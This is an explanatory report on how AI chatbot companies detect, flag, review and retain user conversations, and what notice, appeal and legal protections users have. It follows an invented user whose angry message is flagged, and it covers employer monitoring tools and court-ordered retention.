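# Who sees flagged AI conversations and what due process users are owed

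## What a flag is and what due process means here

Companies that run AI chatbots scan conversations for misuse and signs of danger. A flag is the mark that an automated system or a person puts on a conversation or an account as a possible breach of the company's rules or a possible sign that somebody will get hurt. *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*, by ChatGPT's maker OpenAI, describes warnings and blocked answers as typical responses, and bans as a rare response to egregious behavior. A few flags lead to police reports. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals, meaning reports to police on its own initiative, in the third quarter of 2026, but gave no baseline for comparison (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*).

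Due process is an old idea from law. Before an authority takes something from a person, it should tell them why, hear their side, and let someone with no stake in the outcome decide. This matters for chatbots because a flag can leave a record about a person without their knowledge, and other people may later act on it.

### The records one message can leave

Nora, an invented user, has just lost her job. She asks a chatbot to help her write a complaint about Paul, the former colleague she blames. The draft goes badly, and she types: "I could kill him. I know where he parks." Then she asks for a better closing line. Many people have said "I could kill him" about someone at work, but "I know where he parks" is harder to dismiss. A classifier (a program that scores text or images for how likely they are to belong to a category such as violent threats) gives the message a high score. Up to five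 records can follow.

| Record | What it would hold in Nora's case | Who or what creates it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text | Her messages and the chatbot's answers | The conversation itself |
| Classifier score | A number for each category of harm, say 0.81 for threats | Software |
| Reviewer's note | A judgment that she was venting, broke a rule, or may be dangerous | The person who reads the flagged conversation |
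| Account status | A warning, a restriction, a ban, or stricter filtering from then on | The provider's staff or software |
| Police report | Who she is, what she wrote, and why the provider is worried | The provider's staff |

Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, keeps the messages in a flagged chat for up to two years and the classification scores for up to seven, according to its *How long do you store my data?*. If both are kept for the maximum time, Anthropic will have a score marking Nora as threatening for five years after deleting the messages needed to check it.

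A user's account status can change how the software treats their next message. Anthropic may temporarily raise the sensitivity of its detection models for users who repeatedly violate its policies, and it lifts the stricter filters after a period of few or no violations. Anthropic also concedes that its safety features sometimes flag harmless content and miss harmful content. If some of Nora's earlier "violations" were flagged by mistake, they make further mistaken flags more likely.

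OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduces another kind of record, "safety summaries", which are short notes that a model writes about earlier conversations so that ChatGPT can respond more carefully in later ones. OpenAI limits them to serious safety concerns and keeps them for a limited time. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factuality. Factuality matters more for Nora, because a note that she "has stated an intention to kill a former colleague" would be highly relevant to safety but false.

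### How detection works

A conventional classifier is trained on thousands of examples that people have labeled safe or unsafe under a written policy. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that the classifier learns what the unsafe examples have in common, without ever receiving the policy as an input. It is fast and cheap enough to run on enormous volumes of text, but changing the rules means training it again.

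OpenAI's *Moderation*, a guide for outside developers who use the company's free classifier, explains that the classifier returns a score between 0 and 1 and a yes-or-no flag for each of 13 categories, plus one overall yes-or-no flag for the whole input. In the guide's example, a frame from a war film scores 0.86 for violence, which is flagged, and 0.38 for graphic violence, which isn't. ChatGPT runs on an internal version of the same kind of tool, which checks prompts, answers and uploaded files.

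The system worked as intended, because the violence category covers any content that "depicts death, violence, or physical injury", including a war film. But the score measures what is in the picture, not whether the person who uploaded it is dangerous. The same limit applies to Nora's message, which does contain violent language about a real man. Even a chatbot's refusal can be flagged if it discusses the harmful subject. OpenAI tells developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, not as automatic decisions to block.

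Reasoning models, language models that work through a problem in steps before answering, get closer to the question people care about. The operator gives the model a written policy and the conversation, and the model returns a conclusion with its reasoning. It can consider that Nora was in the middle of a complaint letter and went straight back to it. Context could also count against her, if she had asked the day before what time Paul leaves work. This method takes more computing power. In some of its launches, OpenAI spent as much as 16% of total computing power on safety reasoning. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, it therefore runs small, fast classifiers first and applies the reasoning model only to what they pick out. OpenAI also found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform a model reasoning directly from the policy.

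Companies use a different technique, perceptual hashing, to find images of child sexual abuse. It turns an image into a digital fingerprint and compares it with the fingerprints of images that investigators already know. OpenAI's *CSAM guidance* explains that a match can survive resizing, compression and other changes to the file. New images have no fingerprint on any list, so companies also use classifiers to detect them. OpenAI uses both methods and reports what it finds to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US clearing house for such reports, according to its *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025). Anthropic also uses both on uploads to its own services. OpenAI released another detection tool on November 16, 2026, with *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*. Matching a known picture takes much less judgment than assessing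 a threat, because nobody has to guess at a state of mind.

Some flags come from people. If Nora shared a link to her chat, whoever opened it could report it to OpenAI. A person may then read the conversation, whatever raised the flag. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says people review conversations because automated systems can pick up signals of concern "without fully capturing intent or nuance".

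### Where to set the threshold

A score becomes a flag when it passes a threshold that somebody has to choose. Suppose ten conversations come in. Three are from people who mean to hurt someone, and they score 0.93, 0.74 and 0.41. The other seven are harmless. A thriller writer's scores 0.88, Nora's scores 0.81, and the rest score 0.62, 0.45, 0.30, 0.12 and 0.05. These numbers are invented, but the scores of harmful and harmless conversations generally overlap like this.

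| Threshold | Flags | Dangerous people found | Dangerous people missed | False positives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.4 | 7 | 3 | 0 | 4 |

A false positive is a flag on a conversation that was harmless or broke no rule. At 0.9 there are none, and two dangerous people go unnoticed. At 0.4 the software finds all three, along with Nora, the novelist and two others. No setting gets everyone right, because the scores of the two groups overlap: Nora, who is angry and blunt, outscores somebody who is planning an attack and writes calmly. Calm planners are a real worry. OpenAI keeps its criteria for police referrals flexible because a user may never spell out the target, means and timing of an attack in a chat. Moving the threshold only changes which mistakes the company makes. To make fewer of both kinds it needs a better classifier, or more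 information about the case. (In real traffic harmless conversations outnumber dangerous ones by far more than seven to three, which makes the false positives much worse than they look here.)

Researchers measure the overlap by calculating precision and recall at every possible threshold. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, and recall is the share of true cases that the flags catch. The area under the curve of precision against recall is 1 for a perfect classifier. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports this area for text in each of the moderation tool's 13 categories. It is 0.950 for sexual content, 0.875 for violence, and 0.637 for threatening harassment, which is the lowest of the 13 and the category that roughly fits Nora's message.

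That ranking may partly reflect how common each category is in the test data, since rare categories tend to have a smaller area for that reason alone. The tests also date from September 2024 and used public data, so they don't measure what ChatGPT's internal systems do in late 2026. Still, the results are what one would expect, because whether a text is sexual is mostly clear from the text itself, while whether it is a threat depends on who is speaking, to whom, and whether they mean it.

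Setting two thresholds can soften the choice. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper on monitoring Google's Gemini models, describes a cascade that starts with a probe, a small classifier that works on a model's internal activity and uses little computing power. The probe's result stands when its score is clearly low or clearly high. When the score falls between the two thresholds, a language model that uses more computing power does a second check. Widening the gap between the thresholds leads to more second checks, which take more computing power.

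A lower threshold sends more conversations to human reviewers, who are scarcer than computing power. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that cannot keep up with the millions of ChatGPT messages it is assigned to search. When software acts without human review, its mistakes affect users directly. After Anthropic released Opus 4.7 with an updated classifier, users complained of a surge in false positives that blocked harmless work, according to SC Media's *Anthropic's Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints*.

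### What due process would give Nora

Suppose the provider bans Nora. Notice would mean telling her about the ban and which message led to it. A chance to answer would let her explain that she was writing a complaint, and that she knows where Paul parks because she parked next to him for six years. She would want an impartial decision-maker, at minimum someone other than the reviewer who banned her. She also needs reasons, because an email that mentions only a "policy violation" would leave her guessing which of several hundred messages to defend. If the ban was a mistake, correction should include both restoring her account and fixing the provider's records.

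In US constitutional law, these duties bind governments. According to *Constitutional Law-Termination of Utility Services for Nonpayment of Bill Without A Hearing*, the Fourteenth Amendment requires states, and bodies acting under state law, to give reasonable notice and an impartial hearing before they end a person's services, benefits or rights. The duties generally do not bind private companies, and the leading example is a case against Metropolitan Edison, a private utility in Pennsylvania. On October 11, 1971, the company cut off the power of a customer named Jackson, alleging unpaid bills and a tampered meter. Jackson sued, claiming a right to adequate notice, a hearing and an opportunity to pay whatever she owed. The company replied that it was private and had no duty to follow constitutional norms. Jackson lost in the trial court, on appeal, and by six votes to three in the Supreme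 Court, according to an Oxford University Press summary of the case.

Pennsylvania regulated that utility heavily, and the company had filed its tariff, which allowed it to cut customers off, with a state commission. According to Jurman's summary in *Constitutional Law* (1976), the Court still found the state's connection with the termination "insufficient" to treat the company's conduct as the state's own. An AI provider generally has weaker ties to the state than an electric utility does, and a user who loses one chatbot can sign up for another, so Nora's constitutional claim against the provider would be weaker than Jackson's.

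Once the state acts against a user, prosecutors and courts owe her full constitutional due process. *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that a Florida woman is facing a second-degree felony charge after telling Claude about her violent ideas. The company that flagged her conversation and passed it on did not owe her that process, unless a court were to find that it was acting for the government.

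That leaves contract, statute and ethics as grounds for a claim on the provider. A contract claim depends on the company's wording, which tends to be cautious. Under OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*, the company "may" notify a user of an enforcement action (a warning, restriction, suspension or ban) with details and reasons, and it "may" reassess the decision if the user appeals. It commits to reversing the action if an appeal succeeds, but makes no such promise about the score, the reviewer's note, or a report that police already hold. Statutes can require more. In the July 2026 version of the page, OpenAI directs users in the United Kingdom, Australia and Brazil to separate appeals for actions covered by local rules, and European law adds rights of its own. Where neither contract nor statute helps, a user can still argue on ethical grounds that a company able to lock people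 out of a tool they depend on, or send police to their door, owes them fair treatment whether or not a court would order it.

None of this wording covers flags that lead to no action, because users can only appeal an action. If the reviewer decides that Nora was only venting and dismisses the flag, she faces no penalty and isn't told about it, but the text and the score may stay on file. Anthropic's longer storage periods, for example, apply once its automated systems flag a chat as a violation, whether or not a person agrees.

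People disagree about what should happen to a message like hers. Some want providers to report threats to police earlier, on incomplete evidence, because waiting for a definite plan can mean acting too late. Others would require police to get a judge's approval before seeing conversations. Supporters of notice and appeal accept that companies will monitor, but want users to be told of decisions against them and to have someone else review those decisions. A more technical proposal would have software check for danger without letting the company's staff read what people write.

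## Who at AI companies reads flagged conversations and how long records last

Software has flagged Nora's message, but no person has read it yet. What happens next depends on which chatbot she used and whether she used it through her own account or through a business that pays for the model. OpenAI describes its process in some detail. Microsoft does too, though mainly for business customers. Anthropic and Google publish more about who has access than about the steps a case goes through.

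### OpenAI's review stages

OpenAI described its process in April 2026. Its software analyzes how people behave as well as what they write. When it flags a conversation or an account, "trained personnel" assess it alongside the surrounding conversation and any relevant patterns of behavior over time. Nora's reviewer would see the complaint letter, but might also find that she has written about Paul every night for a month.

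The reviewer can dismiss the flag or give it a low priority, decide that Nora broke the rules, or escalate the case to someone with more authority or expertise. If the breach calls for a ban, OpenAI aims to cut off her access immediately. It may also disable her other accounts and try to stop her from opening new ones. To recognize a returning user, a company has to keep something that identifies her. When somebody deletes a ChatGPT account in good standing, OpenAI removes the phone number from its system after 30 days, but it makes no such promise to people whose accounts it disabled for a violation.

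Milder penalties can matter later too, because OpenAI considers past violations when it chooses an enforcement action. If Nora gets a warning now and doesn't dispute it, the company may treat her next flag more harshly.

OpenAI staff investigate a limited subset of cases more deeply, those with signs of serious real-world harm, and assess the overall risk using "structured criteria". Mental health and behavioral experts help with the difficult cases. If the investigators find an imminent and credible risk to other people, OpenAI notifies police. Otherwise, it may ban the user or take no action. OpenAI's account of the process doesn't list the criteria, so Nora couldn't look up how much "I know where he parks" counts against her.

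### What Anthropic, Google and Microsoft disclose

Anthropic bars its employees from reading users' conversations unless a user agrees to share a chat as part of feedback or the company needs to enforce its usage policy. For enforcement, only designated members of its Trust & Safety team may look, and only as far as their evaluation requires. These access rules don't specify whether a second person would check the first reviewer's conclusion before Anthropic banned Nora.

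Other Anthropic staff may see chats that users have allowed the company to train on. According to Anthropic's *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude*, a small number of people involved in model training get these chats after the company has removed the link to the user's ID. Enforcement can't be anonymous in the same way, because someone has to know which account to restrict.

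Google is more open about using outside companies. According to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, trained reviewers from its "service providers" are among the people who read chats with Gemini, its chatbot. They read a subset of chats to judge whether the answers were poor, inaccurate or harmful, and to suggest better ones. People also review chats to keep the service safe and to handle violations of Google's terms. Users can stop the quality reviews by turning off the Keep activity setting, but the safety reviews continue.

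Google disconnects chats from the user's account before it sends them to service providers. This gives Nora limited protection, because a complaint letter usually has the writer's name at the bottom. Google also can't suspend an account without knowing whose it is, so either its own staff handle enforcement or somebody can restore the link between the chat and the account. Google doesn't say which in its description of human review.

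Microsoft reviews some conversations with Copilot, its consumer chatbot, to improve the product and keep people safe. When it suspects a breach of its code of conduct, a person may read the conversation, and users cannot opt out. Outside research organizations that work with Microsoft can also help review conversation logs. Microsoft gives the example of research into how people look for extremist content.

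Microsoft gives far more detail about Azure, the cloud platform through which businesses use models from OpenAI and others. Classifiers first assign a severity level to harmful text and images. Other software then checks for patterns across a customer's use, such as how often harmful content appears and how severe it is, so one angry sentence would count for much less than a week of them. It also checks for signs of intent, such as repeated jailbreak attempts (efforts to talk a model out of its safety rules).

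A language model may then check a sample of the flagged prompts and answers. When the automated check's confidence is too low, or no automated check is available, a Microsoft employee confirms or corrects the result. According to Microsoft, these employees can only open material that the system has flagged or that belongs to a potentially abusive pattern. They need a manager's approval, work from secured computers and retrieve prompts by request number. When Microsoft confirms abuse, it emails the customer, who typically gets a chance to explain or fix the problem. The customer here is the business that uses Azure. If Nora had typed her message into a letter-writing service that runs on Azure, Microsoft would email the company behind the service, which would decide whether to tell her.

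Google tells organizations that use Gemini through Workspace, its office software, that their content is "not human reviewed or otherwise used for Generative AI model training" outside their organization without permission. A customer could read that as a promise that no Google reviewer will see the content for any reason. But "or otherwise used" allows a narrower reading, in which Google rules out human review only for training. A company that relies on the broader reading would do well to get it confirmed in its contract.

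None of the four companies says in these documents how many reviewers it has or what experience or professional qualifications they must have. OpenAI says its reviewers are trained on its policies, but not whether they are employees or contractors, or where they work. Anthropic names the team but doesn't give its location. Google says it uses service providers but doesn't identify them or their countries. Microsoft is the most specific, at least for Azure, where the reviewers are its own employees. For models deployed in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), the reviewers are also located there.

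Whether "I could kill him" sounds like a threat or a complaint depends partly on the reviewer's first language, and a psychologist may take it differently from a moderator working through a checklist. The number of reviewers also matters, because someone with hundreds of cases waiting has little time to read a month of conversation. The Pulitzer Center describes a tiny OpenAI team facing millions of messages, which suggests that time is short, but OpenAI hasn't published the figures needed to check this.

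### How long the records last

If Nora regrets the message and deletes the chat, ChatGPT removes it from her account at once. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, the company schedules the chat for permanent deletion within 30 days, unless it has already removed the identifying details and separated the chat from her account, or must keep it longer for "security or legal obligations". A flag for threats could plausibly count as a security reason. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) repeats that exception, but neither document gives a maximum period for it, so a user can't learn from them how long OpenAI may keep a flagged chat.

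Anthropic does publish how long it keeps flagged material, which is the two years for text and seven for scores mentioned earlier. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* gives the same periods for business customers, so paying for business access doesn't shorten them. Anthropic normally deletes prompts and answers from its API (the interface through which businesses build a model into their own products) and an organization's "incognito" chats within 30 days, but the longer periods apply to any it flags as violations. It may keep chats even longer where the law requires it, to resolve disputes, or "as necessary to combat violations" of its policy.

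OpenAI creates separate abuse monitoring logs for its API by default and keeps them for up to 30 days. They may contain prompts, answers and data derived from them, such as classifier results. OpenAI keeps a log for longer if the law requires it, or if that is reasonably necessary to protect its services or anyone else from harm. If an image may show child sexual abuse, OpenAI keeps it for a person to review, regardless of any arrangement with the customer. OpenAI keeps no abuse log of text that developers send to its free moderation classifier.

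Someone who uses an app built on OpenAI's API has less control over their records than a ChatGPT user. They have no ChatGPT history to delete, OpenAI keeps its log for 30 days, and the app's maker decides how long to keep its own copy.

The table compares personal accounts with the default terms for businesses. It leaves out zero data retention (ZDR), under which the provider doesn't store an approved customer's prompts and answers after processing them.

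| Service | Who may read | What triggers reading | How long data lasts | What deletion by the user does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI: ChatGPT, personal | Trained personnel | A flag on a conversation or account | Until deleted; temporary chats up to 30 days; no stated limit for flagged chats | Erases the chat within 30 days, with exceptions for security and law |
| Anthropic: Claude, personal | Designated Trust & Safety staff | Policy enforcement, or feedback from the user | Until deleted; flagged text up to 2 years, scores up to 7 | Erases the chat within 30 days; longer periods apply if flagged |
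| Google: Gemini, personal | Google's reviewers and service providers | Quality checks, safety, suspected violations | 18 months by default; reviewed chats up to 3 years | Doesn't erase chats that a person has reviewed |
| Microsoft: Copilot, personal | Microsoft's reviewers; outside research organizations | Quality checks, safety, suspected violations | 18 months by default; no separate period for flagged chats | Removes the chat from the history; no stated rule for flagged copies |
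| OpenAI: API | Not specified | Not specified, except for possible child abuse images | Abuse logs up to 30 days, with exceptions | No stated effect on abuse logs |
| Anthropic: API | Not specified | Not specified | 30 days; flagged text up to 2 years, scores up to 7 | No stated effect on flagged data |
| Google: Gemini app in Workspace | No outside reviewer without permission, on the broad reading | Permission | 3, 18 or 36 months, as the administrator chooses | Depends on the administrator's settings |
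| Microsoft: Azure | Authorized Microsoft employees | A flag or abusive pattern that needs a person's judgment | No current number of days for abuse monitoring | No stated effect on abuse monitoring data |

For personal accounts, Google deletes an ordinary Gemini chat after 18 months unless the user chooses another period. If a reviewer has read the chat, Google keeps a copy for up to three years, even if the user deletes the chat, along with related data such as the user's language, device type and location. Temporary chats normally last 72 hours, but one that a safety reviewer reads may well last longer, because Google applies the three-year period to reviewed chats in general.

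In February 2025, a customer named Simon pointed out on Microsoft's question-and-answer site that the company had removed from its Azure privacy page a statement that data would be stored for up to 30 days, and asked whether the policy still applied (Simon, 2025, in *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025*). A Microsoft employee who moderates the site answered that it did (Singh, 2025, in the same thread). However, a forum reply from early 2025 is weak evidence of what Microsoft does at the end of 2026, and the company's later description of Azure's monitoring still gives no storage period.

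### Why a score that outlives its text is hard to contest

If Anthropic flags Nora's chat in December 2026 and keeps everything for the maximum time, the text will be gone by December 2028 and the score will remain until December 2033. Suppose she triggers another flag in 2030, and the reviewer can see that her earlier chat scored 0.81 for threats. (Anthropic doesn't say whether reviewers see old scores.) Nora says she was drafting a complaint and lost her temper. That may be true, but the company no longer has the sentence, the letter around it or her return to the letter a moment later.

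Saving her own copy would help only a little, because Anthropic would have nothing to compare it with and couldn't rule out that she had edited it.

The score also becomes harder to interpret over time because it depends on the classifier version. A better classifier in 2030 might give the same message 0.35, and the company could quickly check this if it still had the message. Without the text, the only evidence that Nora threatened somebody is the output of software the company may since have replaced for making too many mistakes.

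There is a case for keeping scores longer than text, because text is far more intrusive. A leaked score reveals a category and a number, while a leaked conversation might reveal an illness, an affair or the name of someone's child. Scores also help a company notice a person who returns every few months to the same violent subject, without storing years of conversations. A company that had to keep both for seven years or keep neither might keep both, which would be worse for most people's privacy.

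But a company could keep the benefit and remove much of the unfairness. It could store the reviewer's conclusion with the score, so that anyone who later sees 0.81 also sees "venting, no action". It could delete the score when a reviewer dismisses the flag, or delete the text and score together. OpenAI's API logs come close to this last option because they contain both the prompts and the classifier results, which by default expire together. Anthropic's retention rules don't provide for scores that turn out to be wrong.

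### Flagged chats as training material

Anthropic's users can opt out of having their chats used to train models, but the opt-out doesn't cover flagged chats. Anthropic will still use conversations flagged for safety review to get better at detecting harmful content, to enforce its policies, or to "advance AI safety research", according to a May 2026 version of its privacy policy quoted by ConductAtlas, which tracks changes in company policies.

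What appears to be an older version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* was narrower. It allowed the company to use flagged conversations to improve detection and enforcement, including by training models for its Trust and Safety team. A help page from October 2025 describes much the same use by the team Anthropic then called Safeguards. Safety research is a broader purpose than enforcement, and someone who turned off training would probably not expect their conversations to be used for either.

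The other companies have different rules for training on user data. Google lists updating "safety classifiers and model filters" among its purposes for processing Gemini data under European and British law. Microsoft lets Copilot users opt out of model training, and on Azure it doesn't use flagged prompts to train the language model that checks them. OpenAI doesn't train on API data unless the customer opts in. In its 2025 statement about the New York Times case, OpenAI said that consumers control whether their ChatGPT chats help improve the product, and it mentioned no exception for flagged ones.

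Companies have a good reason to want this material, because a classifier learns most from borderline examples and made-up threats tend to be more obvious than real ones. Nora's message could teach a classifier to tell anger from danger, provided somebody labels it correctly. If a reviewer marks it as venting, the next version may not flag people like her. But if it enters the training data as a threat because the old classifier flagged it, the next version learns the same mistake. Anthropic's clause covers conversations flagged for safety review, whether or not a person has confirmed the flag.

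Anthropic says that when users delete a chat they volunteered to improve Claude, or change the setting, the data stays in models the company has already trained. Deleting a chat presumably wouldn't undo the training of a safety classifier either.

### How a copyright lawsuit stopped OpenAI from deleting chats

Nearly every promise to delete has an exception for legal obligations. In 2025 this exception affected ChatGPT users who had never been flagged. The New York Times had sued OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023 over the use of its articles, alleging in part that OpenAI's models could reproduce them word for word. Records of ChatGPT's answers might prove this, but OpenAI was routinely deleting some of them.

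On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep and set apart the output logs it would otherwise have deleted. In *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats*, the blogger Simon Willison noted with alarm that the order covered even temporary chats and API answers that OpenAI normally kept for 30 days. Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* notes that the court refused within days to reconsider or narrow the order. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld it on June 26, according to Gülen (2025), in *NYT lawsuit forces OpenAI to keep 20M ChatGPT chats*.

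Under the order, OpenAI kept deleted ChatGPT conversations that users would have expected to be gone within 30 days. It stored them in a separate system, where only a small, audited legal and security team could access them, and only to meet legal obligations. The order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, as well as API customers without a zero data retention (ZDR) agreement. It didn't cover ChatGPT Enterprise, for large organizations, or ChatGPT Edu, for education. Individual users, who had the least bargaining power, were therefore among the least protected, although their personal conversations may well be more sensitive than office work.

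The general duty to keep new data lasted a little over four months. TechRound reports that Judge Wang signed an order on October 9 ending it as of September 26, 2025. Willison (2025) noted that logs already saved under the earlier order would remain accessible, and that OpenAI had to keep data from any ChatGPT accounts the Times had flagged. Those flags came from an opponent in a lawsuit and had nothing to do with safety. OpenAI said in October that it would keep storing limited user data from April to September 2025 because the Times was still demanding it. It no longer had to keep conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom.

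The parties also fought over how many chat logs OpenAI had to hand over. OpenAI proposed to search for conversations involving the newspapers and produce only those. Judge Wang rejected this, and in January 2026 Judge Stein affirmed that OpenAI must turn over 20 million chat logs, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. Judge Stein didn't accept OpenAI's argument that this would invade its users' privacy. In March Judge Wang added 88 million output logs from before OpenAI installed a filter to stop its models from repeating protected books and articles, as Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports.

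On July 9, 2026, the newspapers asked the court to punish OpenAI, accusing it of hiding and destroying evidence, according to ABC News' *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026). Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that the accusation includes deleting ChatGPT conversation logs. A company in OpenAI's position can therefore face complaints from users when it keeps their chats and from litigants when it deletes them. In early November the publishers were still waiting for a ruling on summary judgment, a decision without a full trial, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*.

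## When an employer, school or parent sees the conversation

Suppose Nora had written her message while she still worked with Paul, on an account her employer paid for. Her employer could then have read it whether or not the provider's software flagged it. AI companies limit which of their own staff may open a chat, but they give business customers tools to retrieve all of their workers' chats.

### What an employer can retrieve

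OpenAI offers a Compliance Platform for ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu. It supplies logs from the organization's workspace, including conversation messages. The customer can feed these logs into eDiscovery tools, which lawyers use to collect evidence, or into security software that looks for leaks and attacks. OpenAI keeps the logs for 30 days and advises customers who want to keep them longer to download them continuously. If Nora's employer does that, the 30-day limit doesn't apply to its copy, and the employer decides how long to keep it.

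On Claude's Enterprise plan, only the organization's Primary Owner can switch on the equivalent tool, according to Anthropic's *Access the Compliance API*. Anyone with an access key that has the right permission can then use it. Anthropic's *Retrieve and delete chats, files, and projects* explains that the employer's software first requests a list of chats, which includes each user's email address. The list covers everyone in the organization by default, but the employer can limit it to between one and ten people. The software then requests the messages in each chat, along with uploaded files and any documents Claude produced.

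If Nora deleted her chat, the employer could still see that it had existed and when she deleted it, but not its title or text. Deleting it only helps her if she does so before the next export. Anthropic recommends an export method that picks up new and changed chats on every run, so a company that exports each night would probably have her sentence by morning.

Besides chats, the tool covers sessions in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and, in a test version, emails drafted with the Outlook add-in, according to Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Compliance API integrations*. Anthropic's *Compliance API* describes another feature that sends prompts to a company's own security server, which can block them before they reach Claude. A company that wants less information can export audit logs, which record activity but leave out the titles and text of chats, according to Anthropic's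 *Access audit logs*.

Microsoft stores prompts to Microsoft 365 Copilot, and the answers, in a hidden folder in the worker's mailbox, according to *Collecting Microsoft 365 Copilot Data with Microsoft Purview eDiscovery* (davidrobbins, 2026), a post on Microsoft's security blog. Purview, the company's compliance software, lets investigators search mailboxes for Copilot activity, export what they find and protect it from deletion. If several retention rules cover the same worker, the one with the longest period applies.

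### How an alert reaches human resources

An archive is most useful to an employer that already suspects somebody, but Purview can also flag workers nobody suspected. Its Communication Compliance tool scans for threats, harassment and leaks of sensitive information. The employer chooses which workers to cover and who reviews the matches. Microsoft's *Detect and manage risky interactions in AI apps* explains that an employer can also leave all conditions blank and set the review rate to 100%, which sends reviewers every AI interaction the tool covers. For an extra charge, the tool covers other companies' chatbots, including ones that workers open in a browser. Switching to a personal ChatGPT account on a work laptop might therefore not keep Nora's message private.

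Her message would appear in full in a list of pending matches. Microsoft replaces usernames with pseudonyms by default, but a reviewer would soon work out who wrote a complaint letter about Paul. To open the alert, a reviewer needs an analyst's or investigator's role and must be listed as a reviewer for that policy, according to Microsoft's *Investigate and remediate Communication Compliance alerts*. The reviewer can also look up earlier warnings and escalations for the same worker.

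According to Microsoft's *Understand the Communication Compliance workflow*, the reviewer can then close the case, tag the message as compliant, noncompliant or questionable, send Nora a warning, report a mistaken match, or pass the alert to another reviewer. For a deeper investigation, they can open an eDiscovery case. The employer decides when to involve human resources and lawyers. It might make someone from human resources the second reviewer and have its lawyers run the eDiscovery case. Nora's manager might get the exported message, a summary, or just an instruction to suspend her.

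Warning Nora is optional, and Microsoft's description of the workflow doesn't require anyone to ask for her side before the case moves on. Her employer has one advantage over a reviewer at OpenAI, since somebody in the office may know that she has parked next to Paul for six years. But the employer also pays her wages and has reason to fear blame if it ignores the alert and Paul gets hurt.

Few public cases show an employer disciplining someone over an AI prompt, and the better-known ones concern confidentiality or cheating. Samsung banned generative AI tools on company devices in 2023 after engineers put internal source code into ChatGPT, and warned staff that breaking the rules could get them fired. KPMG Australia fined a partner A$10,000 for uploading training material to an AI tool to answer a question in an internal test on AI. Dismissals over a threat or confession in a prompt may be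 rare, or they may never become public because employers have little reason to publicize them and workers have even less.

### What the law requires of employers

Two US federal laws restrict access to electronic messages, but both have exceptions that cover most workplace monitoring. The Wiretap Act, which Congress extended to electronic messages in 1986, bars people from intercepting them. The Stored Communications Act, from the same year, bars unauthorized access to messages in storage.

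The Wiretap Act generally allows interception if one party consents, and courts have found consent where workers kept using a system after clear notice of monitoring. The act also has an exception for equipment that a business uses in the ordinary course of its work. Federal appeals courts have mostly read "intercept" to mean capturing a message in transit, so retrieving archived chats normally falls outside the act. Checking each prompt before the model receives it looks much more like interception, so an employer that uses Anthropic's blocking feature has more reason to get clear consent first.

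The Stored Communications Act exempts access that the provider of the service authorizes. In *Fraser v. Nationwide Mutual Insurance* (2003), a federal appeals court applied the exemption to an insurer that had searched an agent's email on its own system. An employer with ChatGPT Enterprise doesn't run the servers, but the exemption should still apply because OpenAI authorizes the employer to retrieve the chats. An employer that found Nora's saved password and logged in to her private account would have a much weaker defense, because neither she nor OpenAI would have authorized the access.

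Some states require employers to disclose monitoring. Since May 2022, private employers in New York that monitor email or internet use have had to tell new hires in writing, get their acknowledgment and post the notice at work. The maximum penalty is $500 for a first violation, $1,000 for a second and $3,000 for each later one. Connecticut and Delaware have similar laws. New York employers only have to disclose that monitoring may happen, so they can comply without telling Nora that somebody read her message.

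A private employer in most states doesn't have to give a reason for firing her either. But in *Cleveland Board of Education v. Loudermill* (1985), the Supreme Court held that public employees with a legal right to keep their jobs must get notice of the charges, an explanation of the evidence and a chance to respond before they are fired.

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), European employers need a legal basis for monitoring workers, must tell them what they collect and may not collect more than necessary. Regulators rarely accept a worker's consent as the basis, because someone who fears for their job can't easily refuse. Workers can also request a copy of the data their employer holds about them. For Nora, that could include the alert and the reviewer's tag, subject to exceptions that protect other people. This may be her most useful right, since it could show her a record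 she didn't know existed.

The European Court of Human Rights set out a fuller test in *Bărbulescu v. Romania*. Bogdan Bărbulescu, a sales engineer, had opened a Yahoo Messenger account at his employer's request to answer customers. In July 2007 the company told him it had monitored the account and accused him of using it for private purposes. When he denied this, the company produced a 45-page transcript that included intimate messages to his fiancée. It then fired him for breaking a ban on personal use. In September 2017 the court's Grand Chamber found, by 11 votes to 6, that Romania's courts had failed to protect his private life.

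The Grand Chamber told national courts to consider whether the worker knew about the monitoring in advance, how far it went and whether it reached the content of messages. They must also ask whether the employer had legitimate reasons, whether it could have done something less intrusive, how the monitoring affected the worker, and what safeguards were in place. Bărbulescu knew that the company banned personal use, but the Romanian courts hadn't established whether the company had told him beforehand that it might read his messages.

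A policy of reviewing every prompt unconditionally would be hard to defend under this test, especially when audit logs without text are available. Reading one message flagged by a threat detector would be much easier to justify if Nora had been warned. The judgment binds states, not companies, so she would normally have to rely on it in a national court first.

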